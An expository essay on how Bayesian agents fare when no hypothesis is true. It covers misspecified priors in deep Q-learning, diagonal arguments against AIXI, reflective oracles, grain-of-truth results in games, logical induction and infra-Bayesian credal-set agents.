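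### Assumptions that researchers can check

Misspecification is easier to look for in an agent whose prior and likelihood are explicit. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) looked for it in Bayesian deep Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, and the deep version uses a neural network to make these estimates. The Bayesian version has a posterior over the network's weights and explores by Thompson sampling.

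The usual prior assumes that the weights are normally distributed, and the usual likelihood assumes that temporal-difference errors are too. These errors are the gaps between an estimate and the next reward plus the estimate that follows it. If both assumptions were right, the ordinary posterior should work best. But on a set of simplified Atari games, the agent did better when van der Vaart and colleagues raised the posterior to a power above one, which makes the agent more confident than Bayes' rule would make it. The agent did better even in the game for which they had tuned the ordinary version.

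This is the opposite of tempering, which helped in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression by giving the data less weight. A designer therefore can't tell from misspecification alone whether an agent should be more or less confident.

Van der Vaart and colleagues then checked both assumptions. The weights of networks trained on 18 other tasks had more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them much better. The temporal-difference errors failed a test for normality in all 19 tasks examined, and the shape of their distribution varied greatly between tasks. Only the likelihood is misspecified in the strict sense, because a normal prior gives positive density to every possible set of weights.

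Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace one raised the agent's scores without further tuning. A prior fitted to networks from other tasks raised them again and nearly removed the advantage of overconfidence in three games.

Correcting the likelihood was less successful. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a separate error distribution for each game, using an agent already trained on it. With these likelihoods, the ordinary posterior did better than the overconfident one in every game but one, where the agent learned nothing. But scores were much lower than with the improved prior and the old, wrong likelihood. The fitted distributions have sharp peaks, which probably make the network harder to train. They also describe the errors of a trained agent, and a new agent's errors are much more spread out.

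## An agent that is part of the world it predicts

Van der Vaart and colleagues improved their agents by replacing a bad prior with a better one. This kind of fix doesn't work if the world contains the agent, or something that imitates it, because changing the hypothesis class then also changes the world.

### A world that does the opposite

Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which gives rain a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wet days out of n. Each morning a machine runs the same rule and produces whichever weather the forecaster considers less likely, choosing rain if the forecast is exactly one half. The first four forecasts of rain are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, so the weather is wet, dry, wet, dry, and it keeps alternating. The forecaster never gives the actual weather a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, every day.

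The designer might now add the hypothesis "wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one", with a weight of one in a thousand. This raises the first forecast from 0.5 to 0.5005. The machine runs the new forecaster, so the first day is dry, which refutes the new hypothesis. The weather becomes dry, wet, wet, dry, wet, dry and so on, another simple sequence that the class leaves out.

The same argument applies to any computable Bayesian forecaster. A world that runs the forecaster and outputs the bit with the lower predicted probability is also computable, and the forecaster's loss there is at least 0.69 nats at every step. If the class contained a hypothesis that predicted this sequence with certainty and had a prior weight of one in a billion, the regret bound for mixtures would limit the forecaster's total loss to ln(1,000,000,000), or 20.7 nats. But the loss exceeds that limit after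 30 steps. Any positive weight leads to the same contradiction, so every computable Bayesian forecaster excludes some computable world.

The regret bound also implies that no other hypothesis in the class predicts this world well. After n steps, a hypothesis with prior weight w must have lost at least 0.69n − ln(1/w) nats, because otherwise the forecaster would have lost less than it did, so in the long run none of the hypotheses does better than a coin flip.

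### Why AIXI's class leaves out AIXI

AIXI forecasts with a mixture, introduced by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, that gives positive weight to every computable environment. By the argument above, the mixture cannot be computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* traces this to the fact that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that define proper probability distributions, so Solomonoff's class also includes programs that may stop producing output. The mixture's forecasts are limit-computable, so an algorithm can approximate them ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close it has come.

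The problem recurs even with more computing power. Suppose both the forecaster and its hypotheses can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. The best forecaster for this larger class needs more computing power than the oracle provides. The same is true for every oracle whose answers are fixed.

A world that contains a second AIXI is generally outside the first one's hypothesis class. Even in such a world, AIXI's forecasts have bounded regret against every computable forecaster, but it is unknown whether AIXI would act well there.

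### The grain-of-truth problem in games

Game theorists met the same difficulty with players who try to learn each other's strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior has a grain of truth, which here means that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others use. Their behaviour then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. But a Bayesian player's strategy depends on its prior, so each prior has to give positive probability to strategies that are best responses to such priors.

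Small classes can meet this condition, as in Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who is fairly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

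However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is enough to break the condition. For example, a player who defected in round 9 might now want to cooperate again in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class is the first to defect and then cooperates again.

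Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing strategy starts a chain of further changes. If player 2's class gains player 1's best response, player 2's beliefs change, and so may its best response. Player 1's class must then include that new strategy, which changes player 1's best response, and so on. The process ends only when a class already contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

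John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that in many games no class can meet four conditions at once:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class contains simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
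- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.

Matching pennies is an example of the conflict. Each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both strategies are deterministic and both players learn to predict each other, each knows how to win the next round, but only one can, so the other is not playing a best response.

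### What an agent loses by being smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that any agent that is part of its world faces this problem, even without an opponent. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would already take up all the space the agent has, so the agent can't store even one true hypothesis.

Demski and Garrabrant list what still holds and what may fail when no hypothesis is true. The table pairs most of their points with earlier cases and adds one about the agent's own policy.

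| Guarantee with a true hypothesis | Without one | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-loss is at most ln(1/w) above that of any hypothesis with weight w | Still holds, for every sequence | The rain forecaster with two hypotheses |
| Beliefs settle down | They may swing forever | A fair coin with only 0.25 and 0.75 as hypotheses |
| Events with a forecast of p happen a share p of the time | The forecasts may be miscalibrated | It never rained on the days with a forecast of 0.58 |
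| Estimates approach the true values, if the data can identify them | They may stay wrong | The overconfident worker's return of 0.618 |
| The agent learns the value of its own policy | It may expect far too much | The deceptive agent that expected to gain 80 and lost 80 |

The results about AIXI's actions all assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Almost by definition, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior. A version that uses Thompson sampling learns to act optimally in any environment in its class.

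A forecaster in a world that doesn't react to it needs only a hypothesis that is approximately right. If some hypothesis has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per step from the truth, the mixture's average divergence will eventually be no higher, so its forecasts will typically be within about 0.02 of the true probabilities.

The reply is weaker for an agent that acts, since in the bandit problems a small error in the model could cause a loss fifty times as large. It fails completely in a world that does the opposite of what the agent predicts, where even the best hypothesis is no better than a coin flip. Demski and Garrabrant compare such a world to a road whose builders see every map of the planned route and then build the road to make the map wrong. They accept that AIXI is a useful model of approximate Bayesian reasoning with good enough hypotheses, but they think an agent inside its world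 also faces different kinds of problems, such as reasoning about itself.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

One response is to build a hypothesis class that contains the agents that use it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles for this purpose in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability above p?", where T may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle also divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1.

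The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

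Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to define the class of all environments that a program with access to it can generate. They prove that the class contains a mixture over its own environments, with the oracle filling in the non-halting probability. They also prove that a program with access to the oracle can generate the optimal policies. For example, to choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.5, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random. Because the optimal policies can be generated this way, the class also includes environments that contain other agents of this kind.

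The world that does the opposite of the forecast can now query the oracle for the bit the forecaster considers less likely. But this world is one of the forecaster's own hypotheses, so the forecasts must converge to the true probabilities, which they can't do while the world reliably contradicts them. The forecast must therefore end up at exactly one half, where the oracle answers at random and the world becomes a fair coin. The forecaster still loses 0.69 nats per step, but no forecaster can do better on average against a fair coin.

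The drawback is that no program can be a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show, however, that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and looks for rounded answers to the first k that are consistent with running the programs for k steps. It then increases k, backtracking whenever it can't extend its answers consistently. Each answer eventually converges, but nobody can tell when it is close to its final value.

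### What players with a shared oracle learn

Leike and colleagues also show that a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know which game they are in. Suppose two such agents are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. The second wins one third and could win all of them by playing the opposite of the first one's pattern. But each agent's prior gives a high probability to never receiving reward again if it deviates from its pattern, so neither deviates and neither learns that it could win more.

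Thompson sampling solves this problem. If all the agents use it, and act on each hypothesis they sample for a while before sampling again, the probability that each is playing a nearly optimal response approaches one. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that there are other agents. The result does not cover their plans for situations that never arise.

Wyeth and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ordinary Bayesian players who know the game. In a repeated game with computable payoffs, players whose priors cover every strategy computable with the oracle come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mostly about the next round eventually choose heads about half the time.

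This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class breaks the third condition. It contains a randomized strategy that in round t queries the oracle about the tth program on the list and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that has zero probability under the randomized strategy.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. If one adds a small random amount to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same expected value, so rational players have no reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't cover arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. For the games it does cover, the oracle can produce exact ties by how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt.

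All the players must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they consider it more plausible for members of a common culture, the parts of a single mind, or an agent that predicts itself. The players also need unlimited computation, and the theorems don't establish how long learning takes.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

A reflective forecaster can also learn from worlds that none of its hypotheses describe. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this rule. In their counterexample, the other bits depend on the mixture's own forecasts.

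*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that the reflective forecaster learns all such rules. The proof compares it with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the forecaster everywhere else. This hypothesis is in the class because programs with the oracle can compute the forecaster's predictions. The two differ only on the bits the rule covers, so bounded regret forces the forecaster to get those bits right. If the rule and the fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the forecaster's probability for a covered bit is off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average. The theorem also covers rules that give only a range for the next bit's probability, a simple form of credal set.

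The same method restores calibration. Suppose it rains on only half the days for which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.7. A hypothesis that copies the forecaster but gives 0.5 on those days would gain an average of 0.087 nats per day. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it can gain at most 69 nats in total, so the miscalibration can last for only about 800 such days. Calibration therefore holds on every sequence, whether or not the truth is in the class. The formal result uses weighted averages in which forecasts near the edge of a range count for less. The rain forecaster that gave 0.58 on every dry day had no such hypothesis in its class.

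### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as choices made from outside the world. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent evaluates an action by predicting what would happen if it learned that it was going to take that action.

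This matters in games against similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. It cooperates whenever it puts this chance above 5/7. In standard game theory, the agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world shouldn't ignore the evidence its own choice gives about similar agents, though philosophers still dispute this.

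The agents need a hypothesis class that includes universes containing such agents. Meulemans and colleagues construct one in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, and the second uses a narrower oracle that answers only questions about the forecasts of one particular mixture. When a program may fail to produce an output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily, whereas the narrower oracle gives it no weight. But with the narrower oracle, all the agents must share one prior. They can also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

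Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to predict each other correctly and approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly optimal given its beliefs, including beliefs about what its own actions reveal. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Self-prediction can make these errors worse, because the agent may treat deviating from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. For any deterministic policy in any environment, there are beliefs under which the agent would follow that policy.

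### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The other response is to give up the search for a true hypothesis. An agent might know the exact laws of its world and still lack the time to work out what they imply. Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable prior is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. An agent that starts with a computable prior and updates it on each new proof therefore again has no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly as the proofs come in.

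*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the hypotheses with traders. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every mathematical statement, and a share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes theorems over time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

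Suppose a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" pays a dollar if the claim is true, and its price is 30 cents for every n. A trader who sold one share for each n would pay out a dollar about one time in ten and earn 20 cents per share on average, so the total profit would grow without limit. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows, long before anyone calculates those digits.

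Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that such an algorithm exists for every process of publishing theorems. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one, giving each a limited budget, and every day looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders can change only gradually as prices change.

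This requirement also deals with statements about the prices themselves. An example is "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". Buyers would profit if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the statement would be true, and sellers would profit if it were clearly above. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, and traders can't exploit the remaining difference because they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. The inductor's log-loss stays near 0.69 nats per statement, as the diagonal argument requires.

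One could program a logical inductor, but not a reflective oracle. In the limit, its beliefs are consistent and predict at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is far too inefficient for practical use and that they have only poor bounds on how fast it learns. Some of its guarantees are also weaker than those of the reflective forecaster. Without regular feedback about which statements were true, its average error is guaranteed to keep returning close to zero, but not to stay there.

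A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions. An agent could use its prices to estimate what each action would lead to, but bets about an action the agent never takes are never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting those prices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a logic-based agent that can choose between five dollars and ten and takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would pay nothing. The proof is valid only because the agent never takes the ten. Occasional random choices would often correct such mistakes, provided the agent can't predict when it will make those choices. Even then, the results may mislead, because an action can turn out differently when others expect it. For example, a guard who steals once at random may get away with it, but nobody would hire a guard they expected to steal.

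## Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses describe only part of the world

A logical inductor needs no true hypothesis, but it only makes forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel wanted something similar for agents that act, and in 2020 they proposed infra-Bayesianism in a series of online essays. The first, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (signed Diffractor and Vanessa), starts from the observation that an agent too small to describe its whole world may still be able to describe some regularity in it.

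Each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution that fits the regularity the hypothesis describes, and the agent doesn't weight these distributions against each other. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. A problem is realizable for such an agent if the true distribution is in one of its sets, so the agent can have a correct hypothesis without a complete description of the world.

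Economists had studied this way of choosing long before. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains it with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the first urn more highly, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because a bet on red and a bet on black must together be worth the whole prize. But if someone's credal set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays 100 dollars is worth 50 dollars to them on the first urn and 40 on the second, for either colour.

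The agent has to apply this rule to whole plans. If it is offered a bet on red and a bet on black from the second urn, at 45 dollars each, it refuses both when it judges them separately, although together they cost 90 dollars and always pay 100.

### A bet on every bit

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are always 1, and the odd-numbered ones come from a process too complex for the agent to model. Before each bit, the agent can bet one unit at even odds that it will be 1, or decline to bet.

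A Bayesian that assumes independent bits with a single unknown bias learns the overall frequency of 1s. If every even bit and 20 per cent of the odd bits are 1, this frequency is 60 per cent, so the agent always bets. It wins 1 on each even round and loses an average of 0.6 on each odd round, so it earns 0.4 per pair of rounds. The credal-set agent has one hypothesis, that even bits are 1. Under the worst distribution in its set, the bit on an odd round is certain to be 0, so the agent declines to bet on odd rounds. It bets on even rounds and earns 1 per pair.

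If 90 per cent of the odd bits are 1, the Bayesian earns 1.8 per pair and the credal-set agent still earns 1.

A Bayesian with a richer hypothesis class, who learns separate biases for odd and even rounds, does well in both cases but fails if the odd bits depend on its bets. Suppose a machine like the one that controlled the weather in the previous section runs the agent's program and makes each odd bit 0 if the agent bets and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over each bias then bets on every second odd round and loses every bet.

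| Odd bits | Bayesian with one bias | Bayesian with two biases | Credal-set agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 20% of rounds | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on 90% of rounds | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0 whenever the agent bets | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

(The figures are long-run earnings per pair of rounds.) As with the weather machine, adding this world to the Bayesian's class doesn't help.

If the agent averaged the distributions in its credal set, it would get just another distribution, which would make definite forecasts for the odd bits too, as Kosoy points out in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Any distribution that the agent can compute implies that those bits are no more complex than the agent itself, which may be false.

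*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which the part of the world that the hypotheses leave open is an opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The agent can refuse to bet, or bet on an answer, winning 1.10 dollars if it is right and losing 1 dollar if it is wrong. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the agent's answers expects to gain 5 cents, so it bets. But it would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can choose one that it gets wrong. If Omega does so, the Bayesian loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent whose credal set covers every way Omega might choose refuses to bet. A Bayesian could also refuse, but only if it gave enough weight to the possibility that Omega chooses questions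 based on how the agent will answer.

### Learning which regularities hold

An agent with several credal sets gives each a prior weight, as a Bayesian does with single environments. The value of a policy is then

value = Σ w(H) · (lowest expected reward under any distribution in H),

where w(H) is the weight of the hypothesis H. If every set contains just one distribution, this is the ordinary Bayesian average.

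Suppose the agent gives equal weight to "all even bits are 1" and "all odd bits are 1". A policy of betting only on even rounds earns 1 per pair under the first hypothesis and, in the worst case, loses 1 per pair under the second, so its value is zero. A better policy is to bet on every round until the first 0 appears, and afterwards only on the kind of round, even or odd, that hasn't produced a 0. If either hypothesis is true, this policy loses at most one bet. Over 1,000 pairs it earns at least 999, compared with the 1,000 that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis from the start. The agent learns which regularity holds without assigning probabilities to the other bits.

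### Why the agent must remember what did not happen

After updating on an observation, a Bayesian can ignore the observations it might have made instead, but an agent with credal sets can't. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with two environments in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails".

- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
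- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent's credal set contains both environments. Before the flip, the agent should plan to say "tails" if the coin lands tails, since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also plans to say "tails" after heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, its expected reward is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The first plan guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 and the second only 0.25, so the agent should plan to always say "tails".

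Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately by Bayes' rule, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two words then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The missing information is how much reward the agent would have expected in each environment if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The infra-Bayesian update therefore attaches two numbers to each distribution, a scale for the probability it gave the observation and an offset for the expected reward on the branches the observation ruled out. After rescaling, the agent in this example treats COPY as if it gave an extra reward of 0.5 whatever the agent says. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, in agreement with the original plan.

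Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on what the agent wants, because the offset is an amount of reward. It also depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. With single distributions instead of sets, the offset is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### A world that predicts the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains 1 dollar. A predictor that is never wrong has already put 10 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent that merely considers both possible contents of the opaque box finds that taking it alone guarantees nothing, while taking both boxes guarantees 1 dollar.

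Diffractor and Vanessa change the hypothesis so that an agent that acts against the prediction gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. The worst case never includes an infinite reward, so the prediction there is always correct. Taking only the opaque box now guarantees 10 dollars, and taking both guarantees 1. This version works only if the agent doesn't randomize. They also describe a version with a finite reward, which applies to fewer problems.

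### Regret relative to a guarantee

Infra-Bayes regret compares what the agent earns with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true credal sets. For a bandit problem with T rounds,

regret = T · V − expected total reward,

where V is the highest worst-case reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. In the example with the bits, V is 1 per pair. The credal-set agent has no regret when 90 per cent of the odd bits are 1, although it could have earned 0.8 more per pair.

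Kosoy acknowledges that this is a weak standard. The usual standard for unpredictable data is the performance of the best fixed rule in hindsight. For example, an agent could choose at random among four rules (bet on every round, on even rounds, on odd rounds, or never), following each with a probability that grows with the rule's past earnings. Over 10,000 pairs, a standard method of this kind comes within about 0.03 per pair of the best of the four, as long as the bits don't depend on the agent's random choices. It would earn nearly 1.8 in the case where the credal-set agent earns 1.

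But this standard becomes hard to meet when there are many rules, and it may be impossible to meet when actions have lasting effects. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of sequential problems in which regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret relative to a guaranteed value avoids this exponential growth.

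Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and both routes cross the same third road. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips can change from day to day for any reason, including how the lights are set.

Suppose there are 800 leisure trips a day and 400 trips on the third road, and each light has a one-minute cycle. If residents face a red light for half of each cycle at both crossings, drivers wait 200 minutes in total, however the leisure trips are split between the beach and the cinema. If the red phase for residents is 0.4 minutes on the way to the beach and 0.6 on the way to the cinema, the total is 168 minutes when everyone goes to the beach and 248 when everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting has the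 lowest worst-case wait. The city only needs to learn the two averages to find it, and doesn't need to model how residents choose where to go.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kosoy's algorithm for such problems is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that hypothesis leaves unspecified. It keeps a set of hypotheses consistent with the data, picks the one whose best arm has the highest worst-case reward, and plays that arm repeatedly. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the agent earns at least that worst-case reward. Otherwise, the agent can rule out a substantial part of the set, which can happen only a limited number of times.

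The regret of this algorithm over N rounds is of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the regret per round goes to zero. The theorem requires hypotheses that constrain the average outcome with linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 800". The bound also grows with the number of unknown parameters and with 1/S, which is large when the equations come close to ruling out every outcome. For example, suppose the average outcome must lie in a disc of radius 1, and the true hypothesis confines it to a straight line across the disc. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the permitted points extend 0.14 to either side of its midpoint. An error of 0.01 in the line's position can reduce them to a single point, so the agent can misjudge the worst outcome by 0.14. If the line passes near the centre, the same error barely changes the set of permitted points.

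Inequalities are much harder to learn than equations. Kosoy proves that for one family of hypotheses, each of which only restricts the average outcome to one side of a boundary, regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. For D = 21, that is N^0.9.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to problems with many steps and work out which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T, the number of episodes, with an exponent below one. For sequential problems with finitely many states and actions, where each action allows a set of possible distributions over what happens next, they lower the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million episodes, this factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

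Their method of estimation is a betting market, like a logical inductor. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the market's forecasts stay outside that hypothesis's credal set. With a thousand hypotheses, the forecasts' total squared distance from the true set stays below about 12 with 99 per cent probability, however long the agent runs. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

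However, this isn't enough to make the agent choose well. Suppose the true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast always satisfies this hypothesis, so its bettor can't profit, but the agent is permanently too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards.

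### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the agent stores and updates just those. It handles bandits and problems like Newcomb's, with small classes of hypotheses. When given a single distribution over ordinary bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

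In the next test, the chance of reward could change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, whose chance of reward is never below 0.4. In the worst case, this choice falls short of the better arm by 0.3 per round, while always choosing the first arm falls short by 0.5. But the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have chosen the second arm.

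They also tested Newcomb's problem with the amounts given above and a predictor that can make mistakes. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched at that threshold. With 90 per cent accuracy, for example, it expects 9 dollars from the opaque box and 2 from both. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and its hypothesis specified the whole problem. Any agent that ranked policies by expected reward under the same model would have done equally well.

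In the most informative test, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds in one credal set without weighting them against each other. The Bayesian agents give risky worlds a prior probability, and those in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

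| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in. The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm, so each such pull adds 9.6 to the regret. The badly mistaken Bayesian typically kept pulling that arm until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling hardly helped it, and its median regret with that method was 595.2. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

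On these figures, permanent caution is better than assuming safety if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the cautious agent in the risky setting and far better in the safe one. The mistaken Bayesian gives risky worlds a positive weight and can learn about them, though only through heavy losses, so it isn't misspecified in the sense used so far. The experiment therefore tests a bad prior over a class that contains the truth. Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

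### Whether worst-case choice is too cautious

Critics object that an agent that always expects the worst will miss good opportunities or refuse to act. For example, a self-driving car whose hypotheses put no limits on how other drivers behave would expect a crash on every trip, so it would never drive.

But the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it can have many hypotheses. The car's hypothesis class can include a credal set in which other drivers rarely swerve into oncoming traffic, and if that is true, the car will learn it. In the example with the bits, the designer could add the hypothesis that even bits are 1 and each odd bit has at least an 85 per cent chance of being 1, whatever came before. This hypothesis is true if the odd bits are independent and have a 90 per cent chance of being 1. Under it, an agent that always bets is guaranteed 1.7 per pair. Appel and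 Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, so such an agent would earn at least about 1.7 per pair in the long run.

This answers the objection that the agent is paralysed, but its caution is still a drawback wherever the hypothesis class lacks a narrow enough set of worlds. In the experiment with the trapped arm, the agent had no hypothesis that covered only safe worlds, so 100 rounds without a catastrophe couldn't make it less cautious.

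### Choosing the sets

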